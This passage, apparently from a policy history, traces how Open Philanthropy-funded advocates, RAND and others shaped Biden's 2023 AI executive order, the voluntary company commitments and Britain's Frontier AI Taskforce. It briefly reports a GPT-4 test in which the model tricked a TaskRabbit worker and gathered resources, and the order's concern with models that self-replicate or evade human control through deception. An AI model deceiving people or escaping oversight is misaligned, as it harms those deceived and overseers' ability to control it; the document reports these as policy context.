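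Buchanan's job was to help write the administration's AI policy. His best-known work there concerned restrictions on selling the most advanced chips to China. The news site Semafor called him one of their key architects, according to the Washington Examiner. Chip controls are weak evidence of the safety network's influence, because many officials who had never thought about losing control of AI wanted to slow China down. They also fit poorly with Open Philanthropy's 2019 complaint about the pursuit of technological superiority. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had worked throughout his career both to keep the United States ahead of China and to make AI "safe, secure, and trustworthy".

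### The money for RAND

Once Matheny was running RAND, Open Philanthropy began supporting his work there too. *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, a page from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, records a gift of $5.5 million in April 2023. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million in October. Matheny could spend both gifts at his discretion, and he put the money into a technology policy training programme, a research fund, RAND's graduate school and a new centre for the study of China.

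The two gifts total $16 million, the figure Senator Ted Cruz later used, which is consistent with the "more than $15 million" Politico reported. Open Philanthropy lists a separate $14 million gift for RAND's biosecurity work, also to be spent at Matheny's discretion. Including that gift brings the total to $30 million. The right figure for AI policy is $16 million, although the two subjects overlap where AI could help someone make a biological weapon.

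The timing of the gifts matters more than the total. The October gift came in the same month Biden signed the executive order, so it could have paid for little or none of RAND's advice on the order. Only the $5.5 million arrived before the summer, when officials worked on the administration's plans.

### The Horizon fellowships

Open Philanthropy also paid to put technically trained people into policy jobs. In January 2022 Open Philanthropy committed $2,869,940 to a first group of 15 fellows in AI and biosecurity policy. Ten went to think tanks and other non-profits, among them CSET, the Brookings Institution and the Carnegie Endowment. The other five went into government:

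- the office of Senator Martin Heinrich
- the Senate Commerce subcommittee on space and science
- the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency
- the office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy
- the Department of Health and Human Services

The programme then became an independent non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, had helped to launch CSET and had noticed how hard it was for engineers without policy experience to get hired in Washington. Zwetsloot described how the fellowship works in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows take about ten weeks of part-time training and then look for a host. Horizon funds them to work there for a year or two. Most earn $105,000 a year, and recent graduates earn $70,000.

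Horizon explains little about how advocates got a hearing in 2023, though critics tend to treat it as the network's way into government. Its first 15 fellows are hard to connect with that year's results, and none of them went to the White House. When the Chronicle asked for highlights, Zwetsloot picked a fellow who had helped to run a federal programme for free COVID tests and masks. Zwetsloot expected most of the benefits to be nebulous and long-term, which is a reasonable hope for a training scheme.

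### RAND and the executive order

RAND has a much better claim to have influenced policy in 2023. In December that year, Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that RAND researchers had played a key part in the executive order's requirements for AI companies. A few days later VentureBeat, citing the article, described Matheny and Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, as "well-known effective altruists" who had worked together in the Biden White House. According to Politico, Alstott and others at RAND gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, mainly for Section 4, on safety and security.

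RAND described its part more modestly. A spokesperson said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Sella Nevo, who runs RAND's Meselson Center for biological and technological risks, told VentureBeat that the Politico article had a "conspiratorial tone" and that RAND had been advising policymakers for decades. "It is literally what we do," Nevo said. Nevo also denied that the center had been directly involved in the order or had known about it, but the center is only a small unit within RAND, and Politico's report was about Matheny and Alstott.

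Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, raised the issue in a letter to Matheny on 13 September 2024, less than two months before the presidential election (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). In most of the letter he argued that the order was a plan to control speech, and parts of it are careless. For example, he called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, when the foundation's money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. But anyone can check his claim that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" in testimony a senior RAND official had given to Congress.

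The official was Alstott, who testified to a Senate subcommittee on the afternoon of 19 September 2023, six weeks before Biden signed the order. Dewey Murdick, who had succeeded Matheny at CSET, testified at the same hearing, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023). Both men worked for organisations with Open Philanthropy money.

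Alstott (2023) gave his own view, not RAND's, in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*. He told senators that existing AI models could already help terrorists with biological attacks and that better models would make such attacks easier, until one person could cause a pandemic. He wanted the government to oversee computer hardware, training and release, because nobody can stop a model from spreading once its developer publishes it online in full.

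His most ambitious proposal amounted to a licence for the most capable models, though he did not use the word. Independent assessors would examine a project before training, at intervals during it and before release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches. If they found a model was not safe enough, the government could block it until the developer fixed the problem.

| What Alstott recommended | What Executive Order 14110 contained | How close |
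|---|---|---|
| Owners of large computing clusters, for example those with over 10,000 advanced chips, report them, secure them and check who uses them for very large computations | Companies report clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second; the Commerce Department proposes a rule making cloud providers report foreign customers who train powerful models | Partial: no general duty to secure clusters, and the customer rule covers only foreigners |
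| Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations protect them from theft and leaks | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations tell the government how they protect training and model weights | Same threshold, but a duty to report, not a duty to protect |
| Independent assessors review these models before, during and after training, and the government can hold back unsafe ones | Developers give the government the results of their safety tests | Weak: no independent approval and no power to stop a release |
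| A legal safe harbour lets companies and agencies share safety problems | No general safe harbour; the nearest provision is a programme for recording errors that AI causes in health care | Almost none |
| Sellers of gene synthesis services and machines check their customers | The White House science office writes a screening framework that includes customer checks | Partial: the framework binds mainly through federal research funding |
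| Suppliers screen synthetic genetic material over a set length, for example 50 base pairs, for danger | The same framework covers dangerous sequences; the order itself sets no length, but the framework as issued in April 2024 started at 200 nucleotides, due to fall to 50 in October 2026 | Partial, for the same reason |

Cruz exaggerated. The order covered the subjects of most of Alstott's recommendations, but in nearly every case it asked for less than he had, usually a report where he wanted a requirement. It left out his boldest idea, the power to hold back an unsafe model. If RAND wrote much of Section 4, either it had already dropped its own researcher's idea or someone in the White House took it out.

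Both documents use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but this is weak evidence that one drew on the other. Alstott explained that the figure was several times more than any existing system had used, which makes it the obvious round number for anyone who wanted to cover the next generation of models but not the current one. The thresholds for computing clusters differ. A leading AI chip of 2023 could perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the order's figure implies something like 100,000 chips, about ten times what Alstott suggested.

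The overlap on gene synthesis is more telling, because an order about AI would not obviously cover it. People who worry about both AI and engineered pandemics are much more likely to put the two subjects together, as Matheny's circle at RAND did. Nevo conceded that the Meselson Center, whose subjects include DNA synthesis screening, might have indirectly influenced parts of the order other than those on security. But the government already had voluntary guidance on screening synthetic DNA, so officials could have thought of including it without RAND.

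### What the resemblance can prove

Alstott testified before Biden signed the order, so his testimony could have influenced it. But White House staff had been working on the policy all summer, and the two texts could resemble each other for several other reasons.

The hearing testimony and the order may both come from earlier RAND drafts. In that case, their resemblance is good evidence that RAND influenced the order but no evidence that the hearing did. Or both may come from the voluntary commitments that AI companies made in July, which, as Nevo pointed out, already covered the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). Alstott had worked in the White House until 2022, so he may also have known what officials were planning and publicly recommended what they already intended to do. Comparing the texts cannot show which of these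 happened.

The strongest evidence of RAND's influence is Politico's report of written drafts, together with RAND's own admission that it made recommendations. Both sides agree that the White House asked for or accepted RAND's help with the order. They disagree about how much of RAND's text survived, which only the drafts could show. Cruz's letter was overheated, but its request that RAND explain its role in detail within two weeks was sensible.

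RAND was an elite ally, but it did not get everything it wanted. The absence of a licensing requirement could reflect Biden's limited legal powers as much as any lack of sympathy.

### Obama's five months of advice

Obama advised the White House on AI from June 2023 until Biden signed the order at the end of October. *Barack Obama has been working for months to shape the White House’s* (2023), a Washington Examiner account that both men's offices confirmed, says that Biden phoned Obama in June to ask for his help and that they had lunch later that month. Obama then joined conversations with Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and with Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, and Zients's deputy, Bruce Reed. He also spoke to company heads, academics, campaigners and the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer.

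Obama was already interested in AI. His administration had published a report on it in 2016, and he had followed the advances of 2022 closely. ABC News' *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* quotes Zients calling Obama's advice "critical". An aide told ABC that Obama had warned industry leaders about national security as well as bias and discrimination, and his office told the Examiner that he wanted to protect the integrity of information.

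AI ethics advocates could claim Obama as an ally at least as fairly as AI safety advocates could. He is said to have helped with the agreement under which companies test new models before release, which safety advocates wanted, but his other concerns were closer to those of the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. He probably helped safety advocates most by making a broad executive order easier to support, since it combined their proposals with civil rights and privacy protections that Democrats already liked.

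It is hard to judge how much he changed, because the accounts come mostly from aides to Obama and Biden, who had every reason to be generous, and do not identify any clause he wrote or altered. Biden had also invited him, so his role is as much evidence of the president's willingness to listen as of the power of allies. But it does weaken the claim that the White House listened only to Open Philanthropy's grantees.

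### The conflict-of-interest charge

Cruz and other critics argue that a wealthy investor in AI funded the people who wrote the government's AI policy. In letters to federal agencies in 2024, Cruz claimed that large AI companies were "influencing the Biden administration's AI policy from the inside". The argument depends on several claims, some better supported than others.

The donor must have had a stake in an AI company, and Moskovitz did. He was a major investor in Anthropic's first fundraising round, which raised $124 million in early 2021, around the time that Matheny and Buchanan joined the government. The Washington Examiner reports that he moved his stake, by then worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The transfer was sensible but came too late to affect anything in 2023. Open Philanthropy had also committed $30 million to OpenAI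 in 2017.

The critics' argument also requires that Moskovitz's money supported people who influenced policy. It did, at CSET and RAND, though the link is looser than they suggest. Open Philanthropy gave CSET its first $55 million two years before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, so the grant cannot have been meant to protect that investment. The federal government paid Buchanan's salary while he was in the White House, and RAND received much of its 2023 funding when the executive order was nearly finished.

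The evidence that the policies benefited Anthropic is mixed. In 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep controls on chip exports, which shows that it supported the controls but not that it had asked for them. The executive order gave Anthropic new reporting duties. AI companies disagreed about whether such rules favour large firms over smaller ones.

Finally, for the charge that money bought policy to hold, the donor's interests must have shaped the advice. This is the weakest part of the case. Matheny was worried about emerging technologies before Open Philanthropy funded CSET, and that was one of the foundation's reasons for backing him. Even the Examiner, which broke the story about Buchanan's appointment, acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them.

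Buchanan replied that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Congress had passed the personnel Act to bring in technical academics and that both Biden and Trump had used it to hire AI experts. His reply is a good defense against the suggestion that he did anything improper, but a weaker one against the complaint that Matheny filled an important job from the think tank he had just been running.

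Zwetsloot said that Horizon takes no policy positions, lets fellows and their hosts decide what to work on, and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. Nevo defended RAND by saying that advising the government is its ordinary business. Open Philanthropy had said in 2019 that it wanted well-informed officials and feared regulation that came too early. That statement is useful because it predates the controversy by years, but it cannot show what anyone there wanted by 2023.

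A person with competing duties has a conflict of interest, even without proof that anyone gave bad advice. Matheny's clearest conflict involved Anthropic and had little to do with Moskovitz. In 2023, while he ran an institute that was advising the White House on rules for companies like Anthropic, he sat on the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a five-member body with the power to choose some of its directors. The trust's members had no financial stake in the company, but Matheny had a responsibility towards a firm that the order would regulate. VentureBeat reported that his term lasted until the end of December. Cruz mentioned the trust only in passing and wrote as if Matheny were still on it in September 2024.

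One can also object to the network without alleging a conflict of interest. Between 2019 and 2023, Open Philanthropy put about $120 million into CSET, RAND's work on emerging technology and the first group of fellows. When officials suddenly wanted people who understood both AI and government, many of those available had trained or worked at places the foundation had funded. Even if all of them were honest and independent, officials would still have heard more about the risks that worried the foundation than about others.

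## The openness of the White House and the executive order on AI

Biden's White House was already taking advice on AI when AI safety advocates began offering theirs. Its earliest AI policies responded to concerns about discrimination and privacy, and some senior staff had distrusted large technology companies for years. In 2023 the White House was very ready to act but had limited legal power. The president had taken a personal interest in AI, Congress looked unlikely to act, and officials turned to the Defense Production Act of 1950, which let them demand information from AI developers.

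### Why the White House wanted to act

Biden thought the government had been late to deal with social media and that young Americans were suffering for it, Fortune (2023) reported on the day he signed the executive order. Diamond reported in *From ChatGPT to executive orders* (CNN, June 2023) that the failure to regulate social media early also "looms especially large" for White House officials working on AI.

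This regret helped anyone who came with a warning, but it probably helped AI safety advocates most. Their main weakness was that the harms they feared had not happened yet. Officials who believed they had waited too long for proof that social media was harmful were less likely to hold that against them.

Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who ran much of the AI work, had been at odds with technology companies since before he joined the administration. He had advised Common Sense Media, Jim Steyer's children's advocacy group, and helped negotiate California's 2018 privacy law. In 2020 he and Steyer wrote an essay attacking Section 230, the law that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. This history made him a more natural ally for critics of AI's existing harms than for people worried about extinction. But because he doubted that companies would police themselves,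 he probably needed little persuading that they should show the government their safety tests.

Reed counts as an ally in office wherever he advanced the advocates' aims. Unlike Buchanan, he owed nothing to the AI safety network. He had been Biden's chief of staff in the vice president's office a decade earlier, so the advocates found a sympathetic official already in place.

Congress had also just failed to pass a privacy law. In July 2022 a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2, but the bill never reached the House floor, partly because Californians, including Speaker Nancy Pelosi, feared that it would override their state's stronger rules. Republicans then took control of the House in January 2023. Since even a bill with that much support had failed, a White House that wanted quick rules on AI had good reason to write them itself. Officials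 told Diamond that AI would eventually need legislation, but that they could and must start with executive action.

Biden's interest in AI seems to have been real, though most accounts of it come from his aides. In early April one of them showed him ChatGPT in the Oval Office by asking it to turn a Supreme Court ruling about the Delaware River into a Bruce Springsteen song. Reed told Fortune that Biden had also seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software clone a voice from three seconds of speech. As a result Biden made labelling AI content a priority, and he worried about scammers phoning older people in a relative's voice.

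None of this has much to do with losing control of AI. The closest thing in the aides' stories is the *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Reed watched it with Biden at Camp David and said that the president saw "plenty more to worry about". But the film reached cinemas in July 2023, when officials had already been working on AI policy for months, so it does little to explain the White House's openness.

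### AI ethics advocates came first

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in 2022 after a year of public engagement. Digital Watch's *US White House publishes Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* describes this guidance as "not regulatory". In an executive order on racial equity in February 2023, Biden told federal agencies to root out bias in the AI they use. By the time OpenAI released GPT-4, AI ethics advocates had a statement of principles and a presidential order, but AI safety advocates had neither.

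The Blueprint also makes it harder to credit AI safety advocates with everything that came later. Under its principle of safe and effective systems, developers should test a system and identify its risks before deploying it, then continue to monitor it. Officials who later asked companies to test frontier models before release were extending existing White House policy. The advocates more plausibly contributed the list of things to test for, such as whether a model could help someone make weapons.

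The White House had listened to AI ethics advocates, but AI was not yet a priority. Several people who had advised it told Diamond that the Blueprint was an important foundation but that they had worried about the lack of attention to AI policy. Jeff Zients became chief of staff in February 2023, just as interest in ChatGPT surged, and his office took charge of AI policy. Unlike a science office, which can publish principles, a chief of staff can get a dozen departments to carry out instructions by a fixed date. AI safety advocates were lucky to bring their requests to the White House when responsibility for AI was moving from the science office to the chief of staff.

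### From the spring meetings to the Oval Office

In the spring Reed met the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit best known for attacking the addictive design of social media. Its co-founder Tristan Harris, a former Google employee, signed the pause letter and had begun to warn that AI companies were running the same kind of race as social media companies had, with higher stakes. Harris could present AI as the next stage of a problem Reed already cared about, which was surely an easier way into the subject than Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone would die.

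According to the White House (2023), the 4 May meeting with the four chief executives covered how open companies should be about their systems, how to evaluate them, and how to secure them against attackers. All three topics also appear in the July commitments. The extinction statement came after the meeting, so it cannot have put safety testing on the agenda. The official account of the meeting lists risks to safety, security, civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values, but does not mention losing control of AI.

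Officials asked the companies to follow the Blueprint and a voluntary risk management framework that the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had issued in January. The executives agreed only to keep talking. WilmerHale's *White House Announces Initiatives to Promote “Responsible” AI Innovation* (2023) quotes Kamala Harris as saying afterwards that companies had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" to make their products safe.

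Staff did most of the work in regular meetings in the Roosevelt Room, near the Oval Office. Diamond reports that senior officials had been meeting two or three times a week since earlier that spring, and AI also came up at the Saturday strategy sessions of Biden's closest advisers. Officials listed existing regulations that could apply to AI and looked for gaps. By June they wanted commitments from the companies, and a senior official expected an announcement within a month.

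On 20 June Biden met eight outside experts at the Fairmont Hotel in San Francisco. Gangitano (2023), in *Pool Reports of June 20, 2023*, lists them:

- Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology
- Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media
- Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League
- Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford
- Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence
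- Jennifer Doudna, a Nobel laureate in chemistry
- Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI
- Sal Khan of the teaching website Khan Academy

Tristan Harris came closest to being an AI safety advocate, and nobody came from an organisation that worked mainly on catastrophic risk. Reed's old colleague Steyer attended. If the network around Open Philanthropy had controlled access to the president, the list of attendees would have looked very different. The list does not show everyone who had access to Biden, though. The day before, according to the Los Angeles Times, Biden had attended a fundraiser co-hosted by Reid Hoffman, an early investor in OpenAI and a Microsoft board member.

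Biden said at the meeting that social media had shown what powerful technology could do without safeguards, and that he had "a lot to learn", according to press coverage collected in the White House's *President Biden Convenes Leading AI Experts and Researchers in San Franscisco, California* (2023). Four months later, on 26 October, he reviewed the finished executive order with his aides in the Oval Office. They had planned to spend 30 minutes on it but spent 70, during a week that also included a mass shooting in Maine, the war between Israel and Hamas and the choice of a new House speaker. Fortune reports that by then his science advisers and his Cabinet had each held two meetings on AI. RAND and Obama had also given advice.

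### The voluntary commitments

On 21 July seven companies made eight pledges at the White House. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the text, the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023), they promised to:

1. test their models by red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws, with both their own staff and outsiders
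2. work toward sharing information with one another and with governments about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards
3. protect unreleased model weights from hackers and from disloyal employees
4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses
5. help people to recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example with watermarks
6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do and which uses are appropriate
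7. give priority to research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer

The pledges on red-teaming, information sharing and model weights came closest to what AI safety advocates wanted. In red-teaming, the companies agreed to look at biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, the control of physical systems, bias, and models' ability to copy themselves.

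Self-copying is the most distinctive item in the pledges, since few people outside AI safety were asking about it in 2023. The Alignment Research Center, a safety non-profit, had tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources, work that led to the trick on the TaskRabbit worker. But OpenAI had published the results in March, and the companies wrote the pledges together with the White House, so the idea could have reached the final text through OpenAI as easily as through the advocates.

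The pledges about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any already released, and the text listed GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 among the existing models. This left a large gap, because on the day they signed, the companies took on no new testing duties for the chatbots people were using.

Eight more companies signed on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023): Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. For these companies, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. This was an improvement, because a company that never expected to lead the industry could have signed the July version without having to test anything. Apple joined in July 2024.

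Nobody could enforce the companies' pledges. There was no penalty for breaking one, and the White House never set up a way to check compliance, although an official had told Diamond in June that the government would use "appropriate methods" to make the companies keep their word. Some pledges were also too vague to break, such as a promise to "work toward" sharing information, which a company could always claim to be doing.

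### Did the companies comply?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them from what all 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently, agreed on about three quarters of the 480 answers, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

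On average, companies satisfied 53 percent of the questions. OpenAI did best with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple did worst with 13. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the September group averaged 45. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so the extra two months probably do not explain the difference. Most of the July signatories were firms whose business the pledges described.

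The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 received zero. The paper gives the average score as 17 percent in its summary and 22.9 percent in its results, but only 17 percent matches the individual company scores it reports. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show red-teaming on every risk in the pledge. All 16 companies had described their models' capabilities.

These scores measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. Apart from the pledge on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish anything, and a firm with excellent security may have good reasons not to discuss it. The scores can also make a company look better than it should, since it earned full credit for things it would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues compare their results with an earlier check by Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review, who asked the seven original signatories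 what they had done and heard back from six. Heikkilä found progress on red-teaming and watermarks, but less on sharing information or encouraging outside reports. Neither study can show that a company changed its behaviour because of the pledges.

### What the order required of AI companies

Executive Order 14110 gave some of the pledges legal force. Biden relied mainly on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents steer industrial production for national defence and collect information about it. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models".

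The order defines these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (adjustable numbers) that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples: a model that makes it much easier for non-experts to create weapons of mass destruction, one that can find and exploit weaknesses in a wide range of computer systems, and one that can evade human control through deception. The third is almost exactly what AI safety advocates meant by loss of control.

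Companies had to report:

- their plans for training such models, and how they protected the training from sophisticated attackers
- who held the model weights, and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done to make the model safer

NIST had 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming, so for about six months companies would be reporting without it. For that period, the order itself listed the subjects to report on: helping people outside governments with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. But a company had to report only "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on these subjects, and the order did not require it to conduct any.

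The Defense Production Act let Biden ask companies for information, but a licensing scheme like the one Alstott had described to senators would very probably have needed a new law. The rule on foreign customers of American cloud companies rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. For most of the rest of the order, Biden used his ordinary authority over federal departments. He could instruct the Labor Department to write a report, but he could only "encourage" independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, and he had no new money to distribute.

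The order gave NIST much of the technical work. Besides the red-teaming guidance, NIST had to extend its risk management framework to generative AI, write advice on developing such systems securely, start developing benchmarks for dangerous capabilities and help provide places to test models. All of this was meant to guide industry, while the Energy Department had to build its own tools for checking whether a model could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats.

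### A training run near the threshold

Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical definition, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. For computing clusters, it was 10²⁰ operations a second.

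Suppose a company trains a language model on 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed the cluster would perform 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, a fifth of the threshold for clusters, so the company does not have to report the cluster. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If the chips reach 40 percent of full speed, the company gets 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.

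A 90-day run lasts about 7.8 million seconds. At 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, it would use roughly 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 62 percent of the threshold for models, so this model also falls below it. If the run continued, it would cross 10²⁶ after about 145 days. If the company were training on DNA, the run would cross the biological threshold in three and a half hours.

A cluster just large enough to require reporting could perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or under twelve days, if it somehow ran at full speed throughout. The two thresholds therefore fit together reasonably well, since a reportable cluster could train a reportable model within weeks, while a smaller one would need months.

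Counting operations is attractive mainly because it is easy and fairly hard to dispute. But the count is a poor measure of danger, because better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. The order allowed for this by requiring the Commerce Department to update the definition regularly.

### Civil rights, workers and privacy

Unions and civil rights groups also pressed the White House to address harms that AI was already causing in the order. Fortune reports that the American Civil Liberties Union was among the groups that met officials. Large parts of the order's text in the Federal Register address these groups' concerns.

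The order's civil rights provisions gave the attorney general a year to report on AI in sentencing, bail, parole, police surveillance and crime prediction. The housing department had to issue guidance on tenant-screening software, and the Labor Department had to issue guidance for federal contractors that use AI in hiring. The health department had to publish a plan covering the use of AI in state and local benefit programmes and appeals to human reviewers.

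Biden asked for reports on AI's effect on the labour market and on the government's ability to help people who lose their jobs. The Labor Department had to publish good practice for employers and make clear that companies using AI to monitor their staff must still pay them for all the hours they work.

The order's privacy section is thinner. The White House budget office had to review the personal data that agencies buy from brokers, and NIST had to write guidelines on differential privacy, a technique for publishing facts about a group while limiting what anyone can learn about any one member. The 2022 bill would have limited the data that private companies collect. Biden could not do that by executive order, though he could change what the government did with data.

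AI ethics advocates made their largest gains in a provision on the government's own use of AI. It gave the budget office 150 days to set minimum practices for agencies whose AI affects people's rights or safety. The Blueprint had no legal force when it was published in 2022, but the order now required the office to include several of the Blueprint's practices where appropriate: consulting the public, checking for discrimination, telling people that AI is in use, and giving them a human to appeal to.

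Policing remained a weak spot, and the order mostly postponed the problem by asking for a report. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House official who had helped write the administration's AI principles, told Fortune that law enforcement's use of AI was one of the hardest problems inside the government.

### How much went to AI safety advocates

The section on safety and security fills about eight of the order's 36 pages in the Federal Register, and the sections on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy fill another eight or so. Most of the rest covers visas for AI experts, research, competition, government hiring and diplomacy. Even the safety section has provisions on watermarks and on protecting power grids and banks, which people with no interest in AI catastrophe also wanted.

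AI safety advocates did better in terms of legal force, since the order's main direct duties on AI developers came from their part of the agenda. But the threshold was so high that those duties probably covered no model that existed when Biden signed the order. The rules on government AI affected people who were already applying for benefits or housing. AI safety advocates arguably got the most novel part of the order, but the part that AI ethics advocates got had the most immediate use.

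The executive order's shortest deadlines, of 30 and 45 days, concerned matters such as transport and the hiring of AI specialists. Company reporting had a 90-day deadline, ahead of most of the work on civil rights and employment. The official who briefed reporters was therefore only roughly right to say that deadlines ran from 90 to 365 days and that safety and security came first.

Political Wire's *The Politics of Biden's New AI Order* (2023) quotes Politico's view that the order's vast scale suggested an effort to "paper over" tension between rival AI factions. The White House does seem to have adopted whatever proposals from each group the president could carry out without Congress. This openness explains why the order included AI safety proposals, but it cannot explain why it included these particular ones, such as tests for self-replication and a separate threshold for biological models.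 Those provisions required somebody who knew the subject well and had a text ready.

Biden kept control of carrying out the order inside the White House. The order created a White House AI Council of 28 officials, from the secretary of state to the national cyber director, and put Reed, the deputy chief of staff for policy, in charge. Reed was a powerful sponsor for the work, but he would leave with the president.

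### The US AI Safety Institute

Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in London two days after Biden signed the executive order, which did not itself create the institute. The Commerce Department set it up inside NIST, where it took on much of the testing work that the order had assigned.

The White House could announce the US AI Safety Institute but needed Congress to fund it. In March 2024, Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on the institute, a small fraction of the £100 million Britain had initially given its Taskforce.

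The institute gave AI safety advocates posts in government. In April 2024 the Commerce Department named Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, as its head of AI safety. Rob Reich, who had met Biden in San Francisco, became a senior adviser.

Companies had no duty to let the institute examine their models, so it depended on agreements. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave it direct access to their models for risk assessments. Of the 16 signatories, Wang and colleagues credited only these two with sharing non-public information with the government. The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. In May 2026 the center announced early access to three of the country's most powerful models, but Gold, in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, still called it "a tiny part of the Commerce Department".

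## Elite allies in London and the Frontier AI Taskforce

AI safety advocates mostly supplied advice in Washington, but in London a few of their allies got posts with staff and money. The most important were three technology entrepreneurs: Henry de Zoete, who advised Rishi Sunak on AI, Matt Clifford, who helped design the Taskforce, and Ian Hogarth, who chaired it. By the autumn of 2023 they had £100 million to work with, and three leading AI companies had promised to let the government examine their models, though the promise turned out to be much vaguer than it sounded.

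### De Zoete, Clifford and Hogarth

De Zoete advised the education secretary Michael Gove from 2010 to 2013 and was then digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union, according to *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026). *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026) reports that he had also worked with Sam Altman in Silicon Valley.

After joining Downing Street in 2022, de Zoete told Simon Case, the cabinet secretary, that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had warned the White House that they did not fully understand what their models were doing or what risks the models posed. De Zoete arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing, and in early 2023 Altman played Sunak a convincing voice deepfake. Dunn relied largely on anonymous interviews, so the details may not be exact. But if the account is broadly right,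 some of the people who first alarmed Downing Street ran the companies that the government later wanted to test.

The government also heard from independent scientists. Dunn reports that Geoffrey Hinton warned Alex Burghart, a Cabinet Office minister, about superintelligence. Hinton was especially worried that a machine could persuade people to do things, and said that Donald Trump had sent a mob to the Capitol "just from tweeting".

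Clifford supplied industry contacts and helped design the Taskforce. He had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in people starting technology companies, and he chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the government. TIME describes him as on first-name terms with the heads of the top AI companies. He told the magazine that governments had ways of communicating with one another, but until 2023 they had no such ways of communicating with OpenAI and Anthropic. Clifford writes on his website that he led the design work for the Taskforce, and the government announced in April that he was advising on its development until it found a chair.

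Hogarth was the most public advocate of the three. He had invested in AI start-ups and, since 2018, co-written an annual report on the state of AI. In April 2023 he warned in a Financial Times essay that "God-like AI" could make humanity obsolete or destroy it. Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) reports that he wanted companies to do more research on controlling AI, compete less and accept some government oversight. He also wrote that AI was already harming particular groups of people, a point many warnings about extinction left out.

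Ritchie and colleagues note that Hogarth had signed the pause letter. The government played the letter down in April, but in June it put him in charge of its main AI body. Sunak's government knew Hogarth's views when it chose him, so the appointment is as much evidence of the prime minister's views as of Hogarth's.

### Research groups and the Tony Blair Institute

The influence of outside organisations is harder to establish. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research group, surveyed experts from companies, universities and civil society on how the leading AI companies should manage risk. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* describes an "impressive level of consensus" and adds that British and EU policymakers received the results, but this does not show that any of them acted on the findings.

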